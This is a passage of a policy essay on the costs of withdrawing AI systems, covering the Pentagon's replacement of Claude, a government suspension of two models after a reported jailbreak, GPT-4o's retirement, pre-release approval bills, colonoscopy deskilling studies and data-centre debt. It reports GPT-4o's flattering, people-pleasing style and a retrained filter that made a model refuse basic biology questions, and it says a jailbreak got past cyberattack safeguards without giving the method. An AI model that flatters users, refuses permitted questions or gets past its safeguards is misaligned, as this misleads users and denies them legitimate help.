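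Suppliers may share policies as well as flaws, so a customer that objects to one supplier's limits cannot assume that another will have none. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced his company's agreement with the Pentagon, he said that OpenAI's principles also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, and that the department agreed with both. The Pentagon evidently found OpenAI easier to deal with, however, since it reached an agreement with OpenAI and not with Anthropic.

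The department also still depends on Palantir. It can now choose among models inside Maven, but Maven remains its main intelligence platform, and Palantir's Maven-related contracts with US security agencies could be worth more than $1 billion. Replacing a model inside Maven was partly Palantir's job. If the department wanted to replace Maven, it would also have to move the data, workflows and users, and it would be dealing with Palantir, the company that understood them best, as the Post Office was with Fujitsu.

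### A new supplier, and more AI

The Pentagon kept expanding its use of AI while it replaced Claude, and signed contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI. In July a department task force was teaching sailors to build AI agents. By September the department had added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for unclassified work. One official told Vincent that staff had to run work through AI at least once before bringing it to the office.

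The case is fairly encouraging evidence about replacement. Claude had been the only model on the classified networks, the country was at war, many users objected, and the department still changed supplier in about seven months. American telephone companies have taken much longer to remove Huawei's equipment. Saunders called the cost of replacing Claude substantial but put no figure on it, so the value of *C* in the removal test is unknown here. The value of *H* is also unsettled, because the two courts disagreed about whether Claude posed a relevant risk.

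Not everyone found the replacement as good. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems, where GenAI.mil could not yet run the official's own agents or work inside an email inbox. This twelvefold difference is one person's estimate, and it compares two ways of using AI, so most of it probably comes from the missing agents and connections rather than the model. An institution that changes supplier can lose more by failing to connect the new model to its existing tools than by choosing a slightly worse model.

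The Pentagon never attempted withdrawal across the department. It came closest in March, when staff in some offices went back to Microsoft Excel for tasks such as searching large datasets. An official described the shift away from Claude as wasteful, but these offices still got some of the work done, so they had a partial fallback. They also knew that another model was coming, and a few months of slower work is much easier to tolerate than doing without AI permanently.

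Nor can anyone extrapolate from those offices to Maven. If AI lets the military examine a thousand potential targets a day, returning to manual analysis would mean using many more analysts, examining far fewer targets, or taking less care over each one. The Pentagon's choice would depend partly on how it wants to fight. To estimate the effects of withdrawal, it would need to know how long the work takes by hand and how many mistakes people make doing it. It could have started measuring both in March, in the offices that had gone back to Excel.

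## Withdrawing a model overnight

The Pentagon needed about seven months to stop using Claude. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two newer Claude models for every customer in less than five hours. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT just as abruptly in August 2025, but restored it within days after users protested. In the Collingridge dilemma, a technology is easiest to remove before anyone knows much about its harms. The two withdrawals fit this pattern less well than they first seem to, although Anthropic's models had been out for three days and GPT-4o for almost fifteen months.

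### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and gave a small number of trusted organisations access to Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for defensive work.

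Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to withdraw them voluntarily.

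The formal order reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. It used export controls to bar every foreign national from the models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, and both models were offline by 10 p.m. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

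In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure is better read as the number of people who could have used Fable 5 than the number who relied on it, since few people can have reorganised their work around it in three days. The order also left all other Claude models running, including Opus 4.8, which had been the best of them available to the public until that week. For customers who went back to Opus 4.8, the order replaced one model with another rather than leaving them without one.

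Fairly little disruption has been documented. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion, a Californian company that makes legal software and employs developers in Canada, sued the US government and called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". This is an allegation in a complaint, and Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable* noted that the model had been public for little more than three days. Legion argued that it could never regain the competitive ground it was losing, but its competitors had lost Fable 5 too.

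Going back to an older model still took some work. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for every program that called the suspended models. Some programs adopt a supplier's latest model automatically, so a company could have been using Fable 5 without choosing it. The firm also warned that customer contracts, data-handling rules or validation procedures might require a review before a company sent its work to a different model.

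On 26 June the government let about 100 American companies, agencies and laboratories use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 began to return the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also stops harmless coding requests more often and passes them to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that Fable 5 had become worse at coding and refused basic questions about biology.

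Switching the models off probably did not prevent much harm. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one attack demonstrated in Amazon's report. If so, an attacker who lost Fable 5 could have done the same with Opus 4.8, and the *H* in the removal test was close to zero for this technique. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. Officials could also reasonably have worried that a broader jailbreak would follow and give the public the full abilities of Mythos 5, though nobody had found one by the time the models returned.

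### Why GPT-4o came back

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. After users protested, it brought the model back for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

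Needing more time is an ordinary switching cost that falls as people adapt. A preference for the old model's manner can last until a newer model offers something similar. OpenAI addressed both before it tried again, so the second attempt was in effect a phase-out. It kept GPT-4o for another six months and gave GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality, with settings for warmth and enthusiasm. On 29 January 2026 it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT in 15 days, and it removed the model on 13 February.

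Only 0.1 per cent of users were still choosing GPT-4o on a given day, according to OpenAI. If 500 million people used ChatGPT each day, a figure chosen only for illustration, that would be 500,000 people. The model may have been more popular than the percentage suggests among those who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of subscribers.

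Some users were attached to the model itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o as known for a complacent, people-pleasing style. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some people built their own versions as the retirement date approached, and cites a psychologist's view that "feel-good hormones" make it hard to let go. These reports establish that strong attachment existed, but they don't measure how common it was or how long it lasted. If people grow fond of a model because it flatters them, the flaw that justifies removing it may also lead them to resist its removal, which was not the case with Horizon's bugs.

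According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, developers could still use GPT-4o after the second removal through OpenAI's API, which lets other programs call a model.

### Hosted models and published weights

Both companies could act immediately because they host their models. A language model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and software that uses them to produce answers. The weights of a hosted model stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control. A user's computer sends each request to those servers and receives an answer. Once the servers stop accepting requests for a model, it stops working for everyone, because users have no copy.

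Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model and run it without contacting the developer. The developer can delete the original files but cannot delete other people's copies. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99 per cent delete it when asked. The remaining hundred people still have copies, and each can make more.

Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that reproduced the attack in Amazon's report. Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, has published the weights of earlier Kimi models. An American order could stop an American company from serving a model with published weights, but it could not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

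Hosting makes a model easy to switch off, but it doesn't reduce what users lose, and it can leave them no time to prepare. Fable 5's customers, unlike the Pentagon, could not keep the model running while they tested a replacement.

In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which aims to ensure that developers of the most powerful AI systems can shut them down. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the bill along with several others. A developer can shut down a hosted model, but it is hard to see how anyone could shut down a model once thousands of people have copied its weights.

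### Age and dependence

| | Fable 5, June 2026 | GPT-4o, August 2025 | GPT-4o, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time since release | 3 days | Almost 15 months | 21 months |
| Who decided on removal | US Commerce Department | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Main substitute | Opus 4.8, an older model | GPT-5, a newer model | GPT-5.2, a newer model |
| What happened next | Returned after 19 days | Returned within days for subscribers | Stayed out of ChatGPT |

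The first two columns suggest that removal gets harder as people come to rely on a model, which is half of the Collingridge dilemma, but the different causes of the removals could also explain the pattern. Anthropic was obeying an order backed by civil and criminal penalties, so customers' complaints could not have persuaded it to switch Fable 5 back on. OpenAI had made a commercial decision, and many of the people complaining were paying it every month. GPT-4o would probably have stayed offline under a government order, however long people had used it, and Fable 5's customers might also have got it back within days if Anthropic had pulled it for its own reasons.

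The two removals of GPT-4o make a better comparison because they involved the same model and company. GPT-4o was easier to remove in February 2026 than at the first attempt, even though it was six months older. By then, most people had moved to something else. OpenAI also retired GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini from ChatGPT that day, but gave a separate explanation only for GPT-4o. The difficulty of removing a model depends on how much people currently rely on it, which often grows with time but can shrink once a good substitute is available.

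This is compatible with Collingridge, who was concerned with how much else had come to depend on a technology, but two models cannot establish a general tendency. That would take a larger set of removals, ordered by the same kind of authority and with similar substitutes available, that differed mainly in how heavily people relied on the model.

The events of June show the other half of the dilemma, early ignorance, more clearly. Officials acted when few people could have come to depend on Fable 5, but they and Anthropic disagreed about whether the jailbreak was dangerous. Settling the matter took more than two weeks, and the models were offline throughout.

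### Approval before release

Governments could instead require those tests before a model has users to disrupt. The United States already does something similar without a statute. In early June President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models voluntarily, up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. Later that month OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of organisations at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted by the Center for American Progress.

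Two proposals in Congress would put such powers into law. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Under its licensing system, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Independent organisations would do the testing, rather than the government.

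The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before company staff used them and before the public did. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The secretary could also issue emergency orders halting a model. This power would begin almost as soon as the act took effect, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. One sponsor, Sara Jacobs, said the emergency power would be limited to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The act was not law as of early December.

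Testing before release can miss problems. Anthropic, the American and British governments and several private groups spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but Amazon's researchers found a way past them within days. Such tests also would not easily have revealed how attached people would become to GPT-4o.

Whether approval is worthwhile therefore depends on what a late removal would cost. Suppose that each review delays a model long enough to cost users $10 million in lost benefits, that one model in twenty would later need removing, and that tests catch half of these. Forty reviews would then cost $400 million and prevent one late removal. They would be worthwhile only if that removal and the harm done before it would have cost more than $400 million. A hosted model switched off after three days is unlikely to cost that much, but one that hospitals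 and banks had relied on for two years might. Published weights may be impossible to remove later, so the case for checking them first is much stronger. This estimate leaves out safe models that reviewers block by mistake, and counting them would make approval harder to justify.

The main objection is that officials could use the power arbitrarily. Dean Ball, who wrote much of the Trump administration's AI plan and was about to join OpenAI, said the government's approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to ..." (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In August, five Democratic senators complained about unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). A company that cannot tell what it must prove may delay a useful model or seek favour with whoever decides. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes another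 risk, regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules so that few models are approved.

Much of this criticism concerns approval without published rules, and a statute could fix that. Schiff, one of the five senators, later proposed a licensing law. Other critics object to approval in any form because they expect delays to help Chinese competitors, and clearer rules would only partly address their concern.

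Anthropic has privately proposed a much narrower power. Under its draft bill, the government could block a model only if a disaster was foreseeable and close, with damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people killed or badly hurt, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model. On Anthropic's account of the jailbreak, the June order would have failed that test. But officials would also have to persuade a judge before they could stop a model that really was dangerous, and people would keep using it in the meantime.

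## Colonoscopy with and without AI, and the loss of human skill

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, its customers could go back to an older model, but a hospital that gives up AI altogether can fall back only on its doctors' unaided work. That work may get worse while the AI is in use because of deskilling, the loss of a person's or profession's ability to do a task unaided after a machine has taken it over. If deskilling goes far enough, it leaves the hospital with no fallback. In the removal test, deskilling raises *S*, the value of the service lost each year after withdrawal.

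The best measurements come from colonoscopy. A doctor guides a camera through the patient's bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software analyses the camera's video and marks anything that looks suspicious. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

### Polish doctors on days without AI

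At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced this software for a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used the trial to study doctors working without AI after they had become accustomed to it. They compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after. The same 19 doctors did both sets. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience.

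The unaided detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true effect could be small. Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

A before-and-after comparison can mislead because other things change too. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres filled the vacant appointments from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex do not capture, and the reason for the examination is unknown for more than a third of all patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study does not report withdrawal times (how long doctors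 spent looking as they drew the camera out). Doctors who hurried through a longer list would find fewer adenomas even if their skill had not declined.

The drop was also uneven. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the rate for the fourteen men fell only from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, which could easily be chance. Rates fell furthest at the centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good period to be followed by an ordinary one. The study had no comparison group of similar centres that never received the software.

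Doctors found about six advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per hundred examinations in both periods. These are too rare for the study to rule out a modest change in the detection rate, but its data show no sign that doctors began to miss them.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it. Losing focus is different from forgetting what an adenoma looks like, which someone with 28 years' experience is unlikely to do in three months. Attention might return soon after a hospital gives up AI for good. The Polish centres could not test this because they still used AI on some days.

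### Norwegian doctors after the AI had gone

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) did test it in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics carried out 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so the Norwegian rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

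| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept part of their gain, but most of this disappears after adjusting for which doctors did the examinations. The three doctors with the lowest initial rates each did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, in which case doctors would perform worse for a few months after the software was withdrawn but would not lose the skill permanently.

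The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The confidence interval for experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall from 28.3 per cent to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The less experienced doctors also had an average of 17 months to improve between the first and last phases, which could hide some deskilling.

Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection held up after AI arrived. That study has the same difficulty, because doctors may improve over three years anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. On present evidence, the loss is probably smaller than six points and at least partly reversible, but a trial with a proper comparison group could easily change that estimate.

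### Losing a skill and never gaining it

All the Polish doctors had learned to find adenomas before AI arrived, but a trainee who starts with AI may never learn to find them without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes the existing stock of skill from the formation of new skill. The distinction matters for removing AI because only doctors who once had the skill can try to recover it. Suppose a hospital's doctors have 30-year careers and evenly spread ages, and nobody trained from now on learns to work unaided. After ten years, a third of the doctors who learned to work without AI will have retired, and after thirty years all of them will have.

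*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a Finnish IT company that gave up an accounting program in 2015. The program, which was conventional software and not AI, had calculated how much value assets lost each year and filled in the tax forms for more than a decade. The company moved to a general accounting system that left most of this work to staff with spreadsheets. One accountant had forgotten how to do the calculations, and another had never done them by hand.

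Neither had noticed a problem while the program was running. They could not list everything it did, so they did not know what to ask for in its replacement. The company left out one function as a "luxury feature", and about a year passed before anyone noticed that a necessary step in the accounts was missing. Staff eventually recovered by copying the old program's forms into Excel, checking their results against old records, taking courses and hiring the program's supplier as a consultant. One accountant, who used to do this work on the side, now spent most of her time on it. The case describes well what can go wrong, but only three people at the company had used both systems, so it can't be used to estimate how often such problems occur.

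Experimental evidence suggests that using AI can keep people from gaining a skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports that there were 52 developers and that half had an AI assistant. Anthropic, where the researchers worked, reported that the group with AI averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards and the other group 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need to check an AI's work. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

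This trial used random assignment, so it is stronger evidence of cause than the Polish study, but it covers one short task and a quiz straight afterwards. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to AI raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of that gain was still there a week later. But in another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help lowered later unaided performance.

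How people used the AI may explain much of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes found the gains among participants who asked for explanations, while those who had the AI write text for them lost their advantage once they no longer had access to it. In the larger set of trials, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the keener learners may simply have asked for explanations more often.

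Outside experiments, people may sense a loss of skill that nobody has measured. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues spent a year with 42 cancer-care professionals whose hospitals had adopted software that drafts radiation treatment plans. They held 24 interviews, 5 workshops and 52 sessions in which people described their thinking as they worked. Planning became 15 per cent faster, but one specialist told them, "My intuition is rusting," and admitted to approving plans too quickly. The researchers did not compare unaided plans from before and after the software arrived, so their evidence is limited to what clinicians noticed in themselves. Still, approving plans too quickly could plausibly erode skill, and it would look like an improvement in any statistic that measured only speed.

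### Two models of skill and reliance

These studies last from under an hour to a few years. To study longer periods, researchers have built mathematical models in which skill and reliance affect each other. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person who faces many similar tasks and hands some of them to an AI. The person's skill, on a scale from 0 to 1, grows when they do a task and decays when the AI does it. Reliance, the share of tasks handed over, rises when the AI does better than the person and falls when it does worse.

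If reliance were fixed, skill would settle at the same level wherever it started. When reliance can change, there are two stable outcomes, full skill with no reliance and no skill with total reliance. In Huang and Vishnoi's illustration, a person and an AI both start with a skill of 0.5, and the dividing line between the two outcomes is a reliance of one third. Someone who starts by handing 30 per cent of tasks to the AI ends up fully skilled, while someone who starts at 36 per cent ends up with no skill. This is path dependence much like Arthur's, except that the early accidents occur in one person's habits instead of a market.

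In the model, better AI makes losing the skill more likely. If the AI's skill is 0.8, the dividing line for the same person drops to 11 per cent or less, so someone who hands over 30 per cent now loses the skill too. Huang and Vishnoi presented the model as a qualitative picture and did not calibrate it to real people, so these percentages don't show how much AI is safe to use.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use a similar pair of equations. The one for skill is

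d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*.

*H* is skill, from 0 to 1, and *D* is the share of tasks delegated to AI. The left side is how fast skill is changing. On the right, the first product is learning, with speed *α*. It shrinks as people delegate more, because they practice only on the remaining share, 1 − *D*. The factor 1 − *H* slows learning near mastery. The factor *H* + *ε* speeds up learning for people who already have some skill, and *ε*, which Park and colleagues set at 0.01, lets a person with no skill begin. The second product is forgetting, with speed *β*, which grows with both delegation and existing skill.

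Suppose a person has a skill of 0.8, and let the learning rate *α* be 0.1 a year and the forgetting rate *β* be 0.05 a year, both invented for this example. If she delegates a fifth of her tasks, learning adds 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 0.013 a year, and forgetting removes 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.008, so her skill rises. If she delegates half, learning adds 0.008 and forgetting removes 0.020, so her skill falls. Her skill stays the same if she delegates about 29 per cent.

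Recovery is also very slow under the equation. At the same invented rates, a person with no skill who gives up AI completely needs about 46 years to reach 0.5. This is unrealistic, because every trainee starts with no skill and real trainees learn much faster. The result comes from the tiny value of *ε*, which represents how much education can help a beginner. If good teaching raises it to 0.2, the time falls to 16 years. The near-irreversible loss that Park and colleagues describe is therefore most plausible when nobody is left to teach the skill, whereas the Finnish accountants could still hire someone who knew the work.

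In the other equation, people delegate more when the AI is more capable than they are and when others delegate. Park and colleagues simulated many such people and found a threshold in the AI's capability. Average human skill stayed above 0.80 when capability was below 0.80, but fell to 0.16 when capability was 0.90, with the steepest drop near 0.85. In another simulation, requiring people to do 20 per cent of tasks without AI preserved 92 per cent more skill than the baseline. If the baseline were 0.30, for example, the requirement would leave skill at 0.58.

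The data behind the model help estimate its rates of forgetting but don't test its threshold. Park and colleagues chose a rate for each of four fields to match one observed decline, and they acknowledge that such a fit has "zero degrees of freedom". One adjustable number can always match one observation. Their rate for colonoscopy comes from the Polish study, so all that study's problems affect it too. They also fitted the skill equation to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation. This fit cannot test the threshold either, because the threshold depends on delegation responding to skill.

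GPT-4 had already passed 0.85 in March 2023 by their own measure, which compares exam and benchmark scores with those of human experts. Yet neither colonoscopy study found anything close to a collapse in human skill. A collapse may take longer, or benchmark scores may be a poor measure of how much of a job people hand over. Either way, governments should not base policy on the 0.85 figure.

### Who checks the work

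Even people who keep their skills may have little reason to use them. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, extends Arthur's account of lock-in, in which each new adopter makes a technology more valuable to the next, to the choice between checking an AI's work and trusting it. In Hila's model, delegation can keep spreading even as it makes the shared result worse, because each person gains by skipping the checks while the errors fall on everyone.

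Suppose ten colleagues depend on the same records, and each would need three hours to check her share of the AI's entries. Checking one share saves each of the ten, including the person who checks it, one hour of later trouble. Anyone who checks alone is two hours worse off, so nobody checks. If all ten did, each would spend three hours and save ten. Hila argues that people can get out of this situation by communicating and by setting institutional rules, such as a requirement to verify. An office would do better to adopt such a rule early, while its staff can still recognise an error. The argument is theoretical, and Hila's equilibria can shift when conditions change, so the situation need not be permanent.

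Kim, Lee and colleagues make a much broader claim in *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that individuals and whole nations are already starting to rely on AI so heavily that they lose skills and cannot function well when it becomes unavailable, and that this "AI Lock-In" could become irreversible. They support the larger claims only with scenarios, and the colonoscopy evidence is too mixed to firmly establish even the first step, the loss of skill. They are right that AI researchers have paid the subject little attention. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on deskilling.

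### If the machine is better anyway

One objection is that losing a skill doesn't matter if the machine does the work better and is always available. Few people mind that calculators have made them slower at long division. Calculators are cheap, many companies make them, and nobody has a reason to withdraw them.

Colonoscopy is a harder case, but rough numbers support the objection more than one might expect. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of examinations with AI and 36.7 per cent without. If deskilling lowers the unaided rate by six percentage points, as in Poland, to 30.7 per cent, patients are still better off on average than if the hospital had never adopted AI, as long as the software works in at least 43 per cent of examinations. No hospital would tolerate software that failed in more than 57 per cent of them.

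However, this assumes that a deskilled doctor with AI does better than the same doctor used to do alone. In Poland, the detection rate with AI was 25.3 per cent, lower than the 28.4 per cent doctors achieved before AI was introduced. The difference could be due to chance or a change in patients, but if it is real, introducing AI lowered detection even when doctors were using it. Doctors look for adenomas to prevent cancer, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces cancer or deaths from it.

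Someone also has to notice if the software gets worse. A laboratory can tell whether a growth the doctor removed was an adenoma, but an adenoma that both the doctor and the software missed leaves no record until it causes problems. A hospital could have a second company's software examine the same videos, which would help unless both programs miss the same adenomas.

So the objection holds where people using the machine do better than they did alone before losing skill, where interruptions are short or the work can wait, and where somebody can check the results without the lost skill. It justifies using the machine but does not make the machine easy to remove. On the figures above, withdrawing AI from 1,000 examinations means doctors find adenomas in 80 fewer patients if they have kept their skill, and in 140 fewer if they have not.

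### What practice without AI would cost

According to The Decoder, experts have called for safeguards including training, performance monitoring and regular practice without AI. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

If doctors turn the software off for a fifth of their examinations to keep in practice, they would find adenomas in 16 fewer patients per 1,000, based on the trial figures. But they would be better prepared if the hospital ever withdrew the software. The value of this preparation depends mainly on how quickly doctors would regain lost skill.

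Suppose that a hospital does 1,000 examinations a year, that practice fully preserves skill, and that without practice the six lost points would return at a steady pace after the AI is withdrawn.

| Time for skill to return | Patients whose adenomas doctors would miss meanwhile | Yearly chance of withdrawal at which practice pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30 | Above 53% |
| 10 years | 300 | Above 5% |

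If the Norwegian study is right that doctors recover their skills quickly, routine practice on patients without AI does too little good to justify the worse care they would get. Such practice makes more sense for skills that take many years to rebuild, or where AI helps so little that patients would be hardly worse off without it.

The Polish study also casts doubt on whether regular practice without AI preserves doctors' skill. After the software arrived, the doctors in the study did about 47 per cent of their diagnostic examinations without AI, far more than the 20 per cent in Park and colleagues' simulation, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If that fall was deskilling, doing a fifth of the work without AI would probably not be enough to prevent it. The fall could also reflect a change in patients, in which case there is less deskilling to prevent.

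Doctors could practise on recorded examinations instead, which would take time but put no patient at a disadvantage. A hospital could also keep a smaller group in full practice, though that group could not cover everyone's work at once. Learners may keep much of the benefit of practice while still using AI if they ask it for hints and explanations. Withholding AI from trainees would otherwise reduce polyp detection the most. In Norway, less experienced doctors found polyps in 7.6 more patients per hundred with AI, while experienced doctors gained nothing.

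Days without AI also show a hospital how well its doctors would perform if the software were unavailable. It would need many such days, because to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, it would have to compare about 820 unaided examinations from before the software arrived with 820 from after. A hospital that has no record of its doctors' work from before it adopted AI cannot make this comparison.

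## Data centres, power plants and debt

When one hospital stops using AI, the company that ran the software can rent its computers to another customer. If a government withdrew AI from much of the economy, the company would find few other customers and would still owe money on its chips, its buildings and the power plants that supply them. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together planned capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026. Most of it pays for chips and data centres.

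This spending does little to tie customers to one supplier's model, because a data centre can usually run several. But the spending could make AI as a whole harder to give up.

### Sunk costs and short-lived chips

A government deciding whether to restrict AI should compare only future costs and benefits, because money already spent can't be recovered. But past investment changes those future costs. Suppose a data centre costs $60 million a year to build and equip, spread over its life, and another $40 million a year to run, and that its services are worth $70 million a year. Nobody who foresaw those figures would build it. Once it exists, though, closing it would save only the $40 million running cost and lose $70 million of services, so it is worth keeping unless it does more than $30 million of harm a year.

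That advantage lasts until the equipment wears out, and most of the money now goes on short-lived equipment. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that about 75 per cent of the company's capital spending went on shorter-lived assets such as processors, up from 50 per cent a year earlier, according to *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

Suppose a company spends $100 billion in the same proportions, on chips that last five years and on buildings and power equipment that last thirty, and buys nothing more. If each asset loses value evenly over its life, the company would lose the following amounts by shutting down, in billions of dollars.

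| Years of use before shutdown | Value left in chips | Value left in buildings and power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| 1 | 60 | 24 | 84 |
| 3 | 30 | 23 | 53 |
| 5 | 0 | 21 | 21 |

As with Huawei's equipment, the loss is the value of the equipment's remaining life, not its purchase price. A company would write off almost everything under an immediate ban but only about a fifth under a five-year phase-out, and most of that fifth would be assets that others could use. However, the five years start only when the company stops buying. The four big companies spent 84 per cent more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, so much of their equipment is new.

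Chips therefore give their owners a strong reason to resist a sudden shutdown but a much weaker reason to resist a gradual one. Power plants pose a different problem because they last longer.

### Ten gas plants for one customer

Meta is building a data centre, Hyperion, in rural Richland Parish, Louisiana. In August 2025 the state's Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, voted 4–1 to let the local utility, Entergy, build three gas plants to supply it. The plants can generate 754 megawatts each, or 2,262 in total, according to *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (S&P Global, 2025). *Louisiana bets big on Meta, approving major gas power expansion* (Tomich, 2025) puts their cost at more than $3 billion.

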